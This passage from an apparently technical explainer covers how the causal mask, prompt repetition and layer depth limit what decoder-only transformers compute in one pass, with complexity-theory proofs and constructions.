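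The mask also doesn't determine which order should be worse. The model processes whichever part of the prompt comes first, the passage or the question and options, without access to the other. Some further fact about the models has to explain why performance is worse in one order.

Distance is a plausible explanation. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. An image enters the network as hundreds of tokens, so a question placed before it is far from the answer. Putting the question first lets the model use it when encoding the image, and the states at the image tokens did shift towards what the question was about. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question correctly in 27.0 percent of question groups with the question first and 35.1 percent with it last. With the question first, the answer position attended to it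 only weakly, and blocking that attention did not change accuracy. With the question last, blocking it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

The same could happen in the reading tests, where a passage at the end pushes the options away from the answer position. This fits Ok and Lee's findings that the gap grew with the length of the passage, and that it was 22.4 points when the correct option was A but 9.9 when it was D, the option nearest the end. The mask hides the passage from all four options equally, so it can't explain the difference between A and D, though a tendency to choose D when uncertain could.

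Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. When Ok and Lee blocked attention from the options to the passage, every token stayed in place, yet the Llama and Gemma models lost about as much accuracy as they do when the order changes. The causal mask is probably the main cause of the gap in those two families. The results for Qwen are harder to interpret.

### Writing the prompt twice

The simplest way to give tokens information about what comes later is to repeat the whole prompt, because every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models were told to answer without reasoning. There were seven benchmarks, three of which were run both with the question before the options and with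 the options first, making 70 combinations of model and test.

Repetition gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of the 70 tests and a significant loss in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance would have produced only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Repetition improved multiple-choice results more when the options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts.

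The largest gain came on NameIndex, a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method's usefulness. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.3 percent right with one copy of the prompt and 97.3 percent with two. A likely reason is that the first list comes before the question, so the model encodes the names without information about which one it will need. The second list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can identify the 25th name as it reaches it. Leviathan and colleagues did not look inside the models to check this explanation. Three copies of the prompt often worked even better than two.

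A longer prompt also gives the model more positions to compute with, which could help by itself. To test this, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version, and accuracy did not improve. Abhinandan and colleagues found the same with images. Repeating the question after the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 27.0 to 35.0 percent, while adding 5 to 120 padding tokens left it at about 26.7 percent. In both cases the benefit came from the repeated content. Newer models may be able to do more with padding tokens than the models in these two studies.

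The benefit of repeating the prompt almost disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step. Repetition helped in 5 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which puts a second copy into the text anyway. *Replay Before You Reply (2026)* reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 3.1 points when the model was told to answer directly, but by only 0.7 points with default prompts.

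Repeating a short prompt adds little delay, because the model processes both copies in parallel during prefill and doesn't generate any more tokens. Leviathan and colleagues measured no extra delay except with very long prompts on the Claude models. For long prompts, though, a second copy doubles the KV cache and quadruples the number of attention scores.

### Repeating only part of the prompt

Much of a second copy is redundant. The last token of a prompt, for instance, has already had access to everything before it and gains little from a repeat. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, repeat only the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict, on the theory that the surrounding text already implies the others. Their score for each token $t_i$ is its surprisal:

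$$\mathrm{NLL}(t_i)=-\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A token with a predicted probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. Computing the exact scores would take a full pass through the network, so a small add-on network estimates them from intermediate hidden states. The program then appends the words "Pay attention to these key tokens", followed by the highest-scoring 15 percent of tokens.

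| Qwen2.5-3B, average of seven benchmarks | Accuracy (%) | Prompt tokens in KV cache | Prefill computation (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 66.9 | 236 | 1.55 |
| Full repetition | 68.5 | 471 | 3.14 |
| Partial repetition | 68.3 | 280 | 2.48 |

Partial repetition kept nearly all of the gain from full repetition while using about 59 percent of the memory and 79 percent of the prefill computation. Repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less, which is further evidence that the content of the extra tokens matters.

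The gains are modest, however, and full repetition can lower accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-3B from 62.5 to 60.3 percent and that of the newer Gemma 4 E4B from 74.0 to 72.9. Partial repetition raised the original scores to 63.2 and 75.8. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the extra length of a full copy may itself do some harm. Their method also requires training the add-on network separately for each model.

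### Why copies can replace bidirectional attention

Repeating the prompt once lets every token in the second copy attend to the whole prompt, but a decoder still doesn't process the text as an encoder would. The model computes the first copy's states under the causal mask, so each one reflects only the text up to that token, and the second copy has to draw on those states. In an encoder, every state at every layer after the first draws on states that already reflect the text on both sides.

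*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that more copies can close this difference completely. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, a decoder with $\ell$ layers can exactly reproduce the output of an encoder with $\ell$ layers if it gets $\ell n$ extra positions. The paper uses blank padding tokens for these positions, but the idea is easier to follow if they hold $\ell$ further copies of the prompt.

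At each layer, every copy attends only to the copy just before it. That copy lies entirely to the left, so the mask blocks none of it. The table shows where the decoder's states match those of a three-layer encoder.

| | Original prompt | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After layer 3** | no | no | no | match |
| **After layer 2** | no | no | match | match |
| **After layer 1** | no | match | match | match |
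| **Embeddings** | match | match | match | match |

The embeddings match the encoder's because they don't depend on any other token. At layer 1, copy 1 reads all the embeddings of the original prompt, as an encoder's first layer does, and copies 2 and 3 do the same with the copy before them. At layer 2, copy 2 reads the layer-1 states of copy 1, which match the encoder's, but copy 1 can read only the original prompt, whose layer-1 states don't. At each further layer, one more copy stops matching. In general, copy $b$ matches the encoder up to layer $b$, so a decoder with $\ell$ layers needs $\ell$ extra copies for the last one to match at the final layer.

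The decoder also needs a way to restrict attention to the preceding copy. Merrill and Sabharwal add a term to the ordinary attention score between a reading position $i$ and an earlier position $j$:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j+C\,\phi(b_i-1)\cdot\phi(b_j)$$

Here $b_i$ and $b_j$ are the block numbers of the two positions, and $\phi$ maps each number to a vector so that the dot product is largest when the two numbers are equal. If the constant $C$ is large enough, positions in the preceding block outscore all others, and the ordinary score $q_i\cdot k_j$ ranks the positions within that block.

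Under these assumptions, an encoder's proved advantage over a decoder of the same depth disappears once the decoder has enough extra positions. But it needs many of them, and a 60-layer model with a 1,000-token prompt would need 60,000. The proof also assumes hand-chosen model weights and an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. It shows that a decoder can do this, but not that training produces one that does. The copies also add no depth, so the decoder gets the encoder's view of the prompt but still has only $\ell$ layers in which to use it.

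In practice, a few copies can be enough. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned seven decoder-only models to label individual words, for example as part of a person's name. Such labels often depend on later words. When the input contains $k$ copies of a sentence, the attention table divides into blocks, one for each pair of copies. Blocks in which a later copy attends to an earlier one have no masked entries. They make up $(k-1)/(k+1)$ of the blocks in use, which is a third for two copies and two thirds for five.

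Repetition gave all seven models a higher average score than removing the mask did. Qwen3-1.7B scored 79.7 out of 100 with five copies and 75.4 with the mask removed from every layer. The best encoder, RoBERTa, scored 78.5, but it is a much smaller and older model. Kukić and colleagues also found that using more than two copies often helped, contrary to earlier studies without fine-tuning. Repetition may have done better because it leaves the model's architecture unchanged, whereas removing the mask puts the model in conditions absent from its original training.

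## Which problems are provably too hard for one pass?

Extra copies of a prompt make a computation wider but no deeper. If some widely believed conjectures are true, a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems in one pass once they are large enough, even if the network gets wider as its prompts get longer. Researchers have proved much less without conjectures. Their main theorem about networks with several layers is an advance in theory, but it applies only to prompts far longer than anyone could write.

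### Circuits with majority gates

Besides circuits with two-input gates, complexity theorists study circuits whose gates read any number of inputs at once. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. There is a separate circuit for each input length $n$. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as $n$ grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$.

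A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 if it computes with numbers of $O(\log n)$ bits for a prompt of $n$ tokens. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 proof of this. A number with $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible values, so a table of a function's result for every value has polynomial size. A circuit of fixed depth can look up any entry in such a table, and can therefore compute the products, exponentials and divisions in an attention step. Attention also requires sums over all positions, and circuits with majority gates can add $n$ numbers of this length at a fixed depth. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of layers of gates, and $L$ transformer layers become $L$ times as many, regardless of the prompt's length.

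The assumption about precision is close to practice, since 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. Cruder arithmetic would restrict the model further. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) places transformers roughly in AC0 when they use a constant number of bits and their attention picks out a single position. AC0 is TC0 without majority gates, and its circuits can't tell whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones.

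### Inside and outside TC0

TC0 circuits can add and multiply long whole numbers and sort, despite their fixed depth. They can multiply because the rows of the schoolbook method don't depend on each other, so a circuit can produce them all at once and then add them up. This doesn't prove that a transformer can multiply in one pass, because the argument only shows that circuits can simulate transformers. How much of TC0 a transformer can compute depends on details such as spare positions.

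The next class up, NC1, allows only two-input gates but lets the depth grow in proportion to $\log n$. It includes all of TC0, because two-input gates can compute a majority of $n$ bits in depth proportional to $\log n$. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, a conjecture written TC0 ≠ NC1.

Tracking a shuffle is the standard example. Five cups stand in a row, the prompt lists a long series of swaps ("first and fourth, second and fifth, ..."), and the model has to give the final order. The problem is in NC1 because a circuit can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so get through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. It is also complete for NC1, which means that a TC0 method for this one problem would yield a TC0 method for every problem in the class. The number five matters here. Rearrangements of up to four objects break down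 into simpler counting problems that TC0 circuits can solve, and rearrangements of five do not. (The same fact of group theory explains why equations of the fifth degree have no general solution formula.)

Other problems need other conjectures:

| Problem | Complete for | Conjecture that puts it out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Track five objects through many swaps | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Evaluate a long formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
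| Decide whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected | Logarithmic space | TC0 ≠ logarithmic space |
| Do the same with one-way links | Nondeterministic logarithmic space | TC0 ≠ nondeterministic logarithmic space |
| Evaluate a circuit of any depth | P (polynomial time) | TC0 ≠ P |

Logarithmic space covers problems that a program can solve with very little working memory, and the nondeterministic version also lets the program guess. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, so a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would settle all four conjectures.

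In November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the long-standing conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as the computer scientist Aaronson recounted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). That result doesn't decide whether TC0 equals NC1.

Even if TC0 ≠ NC1 is true, we can't derive from it how many layers a transformer needs for an input of any particular length. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that such arguments cannot determine how fast the number of layers must grow with the length of a chain of lookups.

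### One layer and two facts

A prompt might list each person's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then end with a question about the profession of John's mother. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably once the lists are long enough. The proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

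Their proof turns the layer into a conversation between three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Together they can compute exactly what one attention head computes at the token "John", because the result is a fraction whose top and bottom are sums over the whole prompt:

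$$y=\frac{F+G+X}{F'+G'+X'}$$

Here $F$ and $F'$ are the sums over Faye's tokens, $G$ and $G'$ the sums over Grace's, and $X$ and $X'$ the sums over Xavier's. $F$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and $F'$ is a single number, so with $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, Faye sends $H(d+1)p$ bits.

Faye doesn't know that John's mother is Helen, so her message has to work for every possible mother. With $n$ people and $n$ professions there are $n^n$ possible lists, and telling them all apart takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. For four people and four professions, that is 256 lists and 8 bits. If Faye can send only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages, so at least two lists produce the same message. Those lists differ in some person's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier gives the wrong answer for one of them, no matter how much Grace tells him.

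Peng and colleagues also bound the error rate. If Faye's message is $R$ bits too short, the layer gets at least a fraction

$$\frac{R}{3n\log_2 n}$$

of random questions about random lists wrong. A layer with 64 heads of 128 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, passes on 64 × 129 × 16 = 132,096 bits. The limit takes effect at about 10,000 people, and at 20,000 people the layer must get at least 18 percent of questions wrong. The prompt would then have 40,000 short sentences, which is long but not absurd.

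The argument above depends on counting bits, and more precise numbers could carry more of them. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses a different method to prove limits on one-layer transformers even when their numbers have unlimited digits. Function composition, the general name for the task above, is among the problems it covers.

A second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer can bring "Helen" to the token "John", and the second can look up what Helen does. Proving a limit for deeper networks requires a task with more steps and a way to rule out shortcuts in which different positions do part of the computation in advance.

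### A task for L layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found such a task and gave the first proof of this kind for decoders with any fixed number of layers. Their task uses $L$ tables, $z_1$ to $z_L$, a starting value $z_0$, and a query $w$ with several parts. Each lookup after the first needs both the previous result and one part of the query:

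$$i_0=z_0,\qquad i_1=z_1(i_0),\qquad i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell)$$

The answer is $i_L$. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, from $z_L$ down to $z_1$, followed by the starting value and then the query. Each table is far longer than the one after it.

For $L=2$, an example prompt starts with a long table of where each manager works in each month, including "February, Ben: Rome". A shorter table then lists employees and their managers, including "Ana: Ben". The prompt ends with the two tokens "Ana" and "February", and the model must find where Ana's manager works in February.

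A decoder with three layers can do this because the last token can fetch "Ana" in layer 1, "Ben" in layer 2 and "Rome" in layer 3. With only two layers, some earlier position would have to compute part of the answer in advance. The entry "Ana: Ben" can look up Ben, because the table of locations is to its left. But the month comes only at the end of the prompt, so that entry would have to store Ben's location for every month. If the query can take enough different values (for example, thousands of dates instead of 12 months), these locations don't fit in the entry's hidden state.

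That rules out one shortcut. The proof has to rule out all of them, including ones that nobody has thought of.

### A game of forgetful players

Chen and colleagues replace the network with a game. Each player holds one part of the prompt, so the example needs four players, for the locations, the managers, "Ana" and "February". The game lasts $L$ rounds, one for each layer. In every round, each player sends everything they know to all players whose parts come earlier in the prompt. Each earlier player replies with at most $2Hdp$ bits for each token the sender holds. The sender keeps the replies, but the earlier players forget what they heard. After the last round, the player with the query must give the answer.

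The forgetting represents the causal mask, since "February" can read the table of locations but can't change the table's hidden states. The game is otherwise less restrictive than a transformer, because players can send any amount of information towards the start of the prompt and do unlimited calculation between rounds. So if the players can't win, a transformer of the same depth and width can't solve the task either.

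To show that they can't, we only need to find two versions of the table of locations that differ in an entry the query leads to, such as Ben's location in February, but result in exactly the same replies to the last player. The player then gives the same answer for both versions, and it is wrong for one of them.

Chen and colleagues find such a pair by elimination. They start with all possible versions of the tables, group them by the replies they would produce, and keep one large group whose members all look the same to the later players. They repeat this for every round. This is difficult because a reply in a later round can depend on everything the asker has learned so far, so the versions might split into so many groups that each has very few left.

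The mask prevents this. In the example, the last player can't tell the remaining versions of the manager table apart after round 1, so they send the same message in round 2 whichever version is real. The player with the locations comes before the manager table and remembers nothing from it. Their reply to the last player in round 2 therefore can't depend on which version is real, and the number of possible replies stays small. The general proof repeats this step for each longer table.

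Suppose the first table in the prompt has $A$ possible versions, of which $R$ remain at the end. Let $N$ be the number of values an entry can have, and $E$ the number of entries that the remaining inputs can lead to. If the last player always answered correctly, the $R$ versions would have to agree on all $E$ entries, and so

$$R\le\frac{A}{N^{E}}$$

The elimination leaves more versions than that, so at least two of them disagree on an entry that matters. It follows that a decoder with $L$ layers cannot solve the $L$-step task on a prompt of $n$ tokens when

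$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

provided that $L$ is not much larger than $\log\log n$.

### Depth, encoders and chain of thought

Other arrangements solve the same task with very little width, which gives three corollaries. In the table, "small" means that the number of heads, the dimension and the precision grow only as a power of $\log n$.

| Model | Layers | Width needed for the $L$-step task |
|---|---|---|
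| Decoder | $L$ | More than $n^{2^{-4L}}$ |
| Decoder | $L+1$ | Small |
| Encoder | At most $2\log_2 L+1$ | Small |
| Decoder with chain of thought | 1 | Small |

Adding one layer lets the decoder use a width that barely grows with $n$, rather than one that must grow as a power of $n$. The deeper decoder needs only one attention head per layer and does the lookups in order, as in the three-layer example. A one-layer decoder can do the same lookups if it writes each result as a token. Earlier proofs that chain of thought adds power relied on unproved conjectures about circuits.

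The encoder saves layers because every position can read the query in layer 1. All the table entries can then chain their lookups in parallel, covering two steps, then four, then eight. This uses fewer layers only for longer tasks. At $L=4$ the encoder's bound is five layers, the same number a decoder needs, but at $L=64$ the bound is 13 layers, while a decoder needs 65.

The order of the prompt matters as much as the mask. If the query came first, a decoder could use the encoder's method, because the query and all the tables an entry needs for later steps would be to its left. So the theorem applies to prompts in which the crucial information comes last, and doesn't show that decoders are bad at chained lookups in general.

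Encoders also have limits that decoders don't. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) compares the two as next-token predictors. With one layer they are equivalent, because only the output at the last position counts and that position reads the whole text in both. With two or more layers, there are decoders that no encoder can reproduce exactly, and encoders that no decoder with distinct position vectors can reproduce. This is consistent with Kolaitis and Sengupta's result that encoders are more powerful at recognising formal languages, because recognition takes a single yes or no at the end of the text, while Ewer and colleagues require the right output after every token, for arbitrary real-valued inputs. They acknowledge that this setting isn't very realistic.

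Ewer and colleagues also propose a task that should be easy for encoders and very hard for decoders. Given $n$ numbers, the model must count the pairs whose sum, together with the last number, is divisible by $n$. A decoder can't do useful work on this at earlier tokens, because neither $n$ nor the last number is available there. Ewer and colleagues argue that a decoder of fixed width would need a number of layers proportional to $n$. Their argument depends on their own conjecture that any algorithm for the task needs either about $n^2$ steps after the last number arrives or memory for about $n$ values specific to that $n$. The main evidence for the conjecture is that the two algorithms they consider best both fit this pattern, which is much weaker support than TC0 ≠ NC1 has.

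### Why encoders escape the proof

No similar theorem exists for encoders. Chen and colleagues explain that one would be hard to prove because it would also prove something about symmetric circuits, which complexity theorists have struggled with for decades. The output of a symmetric gate depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. Examples include majority and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd).

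Attention is well suited to imitating such gates because a head can average the relevant bits, and multiplying the average by their number gives the count. Chen and colleagues place the gates of a circuit at different positions of an encoder and show that six encoder layers can simulate one layer of gates. For a circuit with $s$ wires, their encoder needs a width $Hdp$ of about $(s/n)^2$. Proving that a task requires encoders of width $n^{\varepsilon}$, for some constant $\varepsilon$ above zero, would therefore prove that symmetric circuits for it need about $n^{1+\varepsilon/2}$ wires. In 2024, researchers had no such result even for circuits with three layers of gates, which correspond to an encoder with 18 layers.

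A decoder can't imitate a circuit this way, because a circuit's wires can run in any direction and a gate placed at position 10 of a decoder can't read one at position 500. A limit on decoders therefore doesn't imply one on circuits, and the proof can use the mask. In the game for an encoder, the player with the table of locations would remember after round 1 that the question is about February, and the elimination argument would fail.

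Circuit lower bounds have improved since then, but not by enough. In November 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved a new lower bound for checking whether all items in a list of $n$ are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bound grows as $n$ times a power of $\log n$, while all earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only linearly. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked proof and formalised the step from OpenAI's algebraic networks to circuits with two-input gates. A symmetric gate with $s$ wires can be replaced by a number of two-input gates proportional to $s$, so the bound also holds for symmetric circuits. An encoder theorem of the kind described above would imply a bound of $n^{1+\varepsilon/2}$, which grows much faster.

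### How long must the prompt be?

The exponent in the theorem for $L$ layers is so small that, for a prompt of a million tokens, the theorem covers only one-layer decoders with $Hdp$ up to 2.4 and two-layer decoders with $Hdp$ up to 1.06. No such decoder exists, because the precision $p$ alone must be about 20 bits to tell a million positions apart. The table also gives the prompt length at which the theorem would start to apply to a decoder with 64 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits ($Hdp = 131{,}072$).

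| Layers | Largest $Hdp$ covered at 1,000,000 tokens | Prompt length needed for $Hdp$ = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | About $10^{82}$ tokens |
| 2 | 1.06 | About $10^{1310}$ tokens |
| 3 | 1.003 | About $10^{20{,}961}$ tokens |

The theorem would apply to even a one-layer decoder with a single head and a single number per head only if the prompt had more than $10^{32}$ tokens, so it has no direct consequences for any real model.

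The true limit for two or ten layers could apply at ordinary prompt lengths, but nobody has proved that it does. On a very similar problem, the proof by Peng and colleagues applies to a single layer of the same size at about 10,000 people, so most of the gap at one layer comes from the method of proof. The elimination argument needs each table's length to be a large power of the next one's, and these powers multiply with every layer.

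The theorem is also limited in two other ways. It guarantees only that an $L$-layer decoder of limited width fails on at least one input, while the one-layer result gives an error rate. It also allows the feed-forward steps to compute any function of a hidden state. This makes the result mathematically stronger, but it means the theorem applies only to facts in the prompt. If a model has learned from training where Pelé was born and what the capital of Brazil is, the theorem does not rule out that it could go from one to the other inside a single feed-forward step.

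### Do newer results come closer?

Several papers from 2026 extend the theorem to other designs. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) covers networks that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less compute. A network with too few ordinary attention layers for the composition task still can't solve it with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers for each ordinary one, which is 4,096 at $L=2$. But the proof uses prompts of up to $(Hdp)^{4\cdot16^L}$ tokens, so the exponent grows as quickly with depth as in the original theorem.

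Arunachalam and colleagues use the method to compare transformers with quantum computers. They construct a task that very shallow quantum circuits can solve, but a decoder of fixed depth needs a width that grows as a power of $n$ to solve it. Their task is more general than the one Chen and colleagues used, but their bound is weaker.

*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) gets a much better exponent from an older result on communication. For a chain of $q$ functions, the messages must be about $n^{1/q}$ bits long, up to a constant factor. With $n$ at a million, that is about 1,000 bits for two functions and 100 for three, rather than numbers close to 1. But the result covers a one-way game in which the players speak in a fixed order. A transformer has a new round of communication at every layer, so the bound doesn't carry over. None of these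 papers brings the theorem for ordinary decoders close to applying at the length of real prompts.

It is also unclear how far results about composition apply to other problems. Chen and colleagues offer their theorem as a theoretical justification for 2023 experiments in which language models struggled to multiply long numbers and solve logic puzzles. But multiplication is in TC0, so the conjectures about circuits don't rule it out, and the composition theorem would cover it only if someone showed that a method for multiplying also solves the composition task. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a composition limit for state-space models and makes a more careful claim about other problems. The limit transfers to another problem only if a translation between the two preserves the resources used and the order of the input.

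Chen and colleagues' result does not cover simple chains of lookups, such as "What is the capital of the country where Pelé was born?", in which each step needs only the previous result. In their task, each step after the first also needs part of the query. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, whether a comparable limit holds for simple chains appeared to be an open question in 2025. The paper proves one only for transformers with restricted attention patterns.

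### A 100-layer network and a short prompt

All the results about TC0, and the theorem of Chen and colleagues, apply as prompts grow without limit. At any fixed maximum length, a problem has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a shallow network could store every answer in a table. For 100 swaps of five cups, with ten possible swaps each time, that table would need $10^{100}$ entries. Nobody could build it, but these results don't rule it out, because they don't restrict what a network can do below a given length.

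Depth that grows only as $\log n$ also stays small at practical input sizes. Merging swaps in pairs takes about 20 rounds for a million swaps. If each round took a few layers at most, a 100-layer network could be deep enough for the whole series. So even if TC0 ≠ NC1, such a network could still track a shuffle correctly on every prompt it receives. This doesn't establish whether training would produce a network that merges swaps this way.

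If the conjecture is true, any single network of this kind will fail to track shuffles of some length, however it is trained, unless it gets more layers or writes out intermediate steps. This holds even if its numerical precision grows as $\log n$ and the width of its hidden states grows polynomially with the prompt length $n$. The conjecture doesn't determine the length at which a model fails, which could be a thousand swaps for one model and far beyond any real prompt for another.

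In an early result of this type, Hahn proved in 2020 that no transformer can determine, for inputs of every length, whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones or whether brackets match. Peng and colleagues report that these limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have since built transformers that do both tasks reliably at all practical lengths. Hahn's proof also assumed that attention selects single positions. Chen and colleagues note that two layers are enough for both tasks with the softmax attention that real models use.

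## How can a multi-step computation be spread over the layers?

How many steps fit into one pass depends on how the network arranges them. Eight dependent steps can take eight layers, three layers, or just one if the network has stored the results in advance. Two examples help to compare these schemes. The first is a prompt containing facts such as "Ana reports to Ben" and "Ben reports to Cleo", followed by the question of who is eight levels above Ana. The second is the five-cup shuffle, now with eight swaps. For simplicity, assume each fact or swap takes up one position.

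### One step per layer

The most direct method follows the chain at the last position of the prompt, one step per layer. Layer 1 fetches Ben, layer 2 uses "Ben" to fetch Cleo, and so on until layer 8 fetches the answer. The hidden state only has to hold the current name and the number of levels left. The causal mask lets the last position read every fact, so the order of the facts doesn't matter.

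With the cups, the computation moves one position to the right at each layer. After layer 1, the first swap's position holds the order after one swap. In layer 2, the second swap's position applies its own swap to that order, and after layer 8 the last position holds the final order. Each layer needs only the rule for applying one swap, but 100 swaps would take 100 layers.

### Doubling the distance

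Like the circuit for this shuffle, a network can merge neighbouring swaps at all positions at once, without using the starting order. The table shows which swaps each position covers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After layer 3** | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |
| **After layer 2** | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
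| **After layer 1** | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| **Embeddings** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In layer $\ell$, each position attends to the position $2^{\ell-1}$ places to its left, which the causal mask allows. Eight swaps take three layers, and 100 swaps take seven.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this works for any system with a fixed number of states. It requires more width, because a position has to store where every possible starting state would end up. For a system with 100 states, storing the current state takes about 7 bits, while storing a full map from starting states to final states takes about 660. In their construction, the width of the hidden states grows in proportion to the number of system states, and the width of the feed-forward layers grows with its square.

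Each layer can also double the number of levels a model follows in a chain of facts. In one layer, the position of "Ana reports to Ben" attends to "Ben reports to Cleo" and links Ana to Cleo, two levels up. Other positions combine their facts in the same way, so the next two layers can extend Ana's link to four levels and then eight. One more layer brings the answer to the end of the prompt.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove a version of this for decoders, using strings of letters. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", and the "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". For $k$ hops, a decoder needs only

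$$L=\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers, with one attention head each and hidden states of a fixed size. Eight hops take five layers, two for the first hop and three for the doublings.

Small networks learned from examples to spread a multi-step computation over their layers. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on tasks of up to 16 hops on strings of 100 letters. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. The attention patterns also matched intermediate results from the proof.

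### Why the order of the facts matters

Every hop in the letter task leads to the left, so the causal mask allows it. In the reporting chain, the model can look up Ben's boss while processing "Ana reports to Ben" only if the prompt has already stated who that boss is. Doubling therefore works as described if the prompt lists the facts from the top of the company down.

If the list starts with Ana, each fact has to merge with an earlier one instead. At the position of "Ben reports to Cleo", the model attends to the earlier fact that Ana reports to Ben and links Ana to Cleo. This gets harder if several people report to Ben, because that position then has to keep track of all of them. In a shuffled list, some pairs of facts can merge only in one direction and some only in the other. Following the chain one step per layer avoids these problems. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes a network that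 works this way, a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. Trained on shuffled lists of links, it followed them forward even where the backward route was shorter.

Without the mask, a network can cover distance even faster. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that reads a table of links between points and decides which points are connected. Suppose each point's state covers everything within $r$ links. Attention can match two points up to $2r$ links apart, because their areas overlap, and then bring in the second point's area, which adds another $r$. The distance triples at every layer, so $L$ layers cover $3^L$ links and two layers are enough for eight hops. Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of non-negative weights does better.

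Training doesn't always find this method. Ye and colleagues' two-layer models were almost perfect on new random networks like those in training, but almost always failed on two separate chains of ten points, where no path is longer than nine links. Too many training examples had contained paths beyond the models' reach, so the models learned to guess from how many links each point has. When the researchers trained models only on examples within reach, the models learned the exact method.

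Other work on search finds similar growth. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that a trained network stored in each point's state the set of points reachable from it, and that its layers merged these sets. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that in models that write out a search move by move, each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead the model can check before a move.

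### Storing the answers in advance

A network can also skip steps by memorising their combined result. A full list of answers for eight swaps would have $10^8$ entries, but the network could instead handle the swaps in blocks. The table compares the options, assuming a fixed starting order and plain lookup tables.

| Scheme for eight swaps | Layers | Cases that one layer must cover, at most |
|---|---|---|
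| One step per layer | 8 | 1,200 (120 orders × 10 swaps) |
| Doubling | 3 | 14,400 (120 × 120 rearrangements) |
| Two memorised blocks of four swaps | 2 | 1,200,000 (120 orders × 10,000 lists) |
| Everything memorised | 1 | 100,000,000 |

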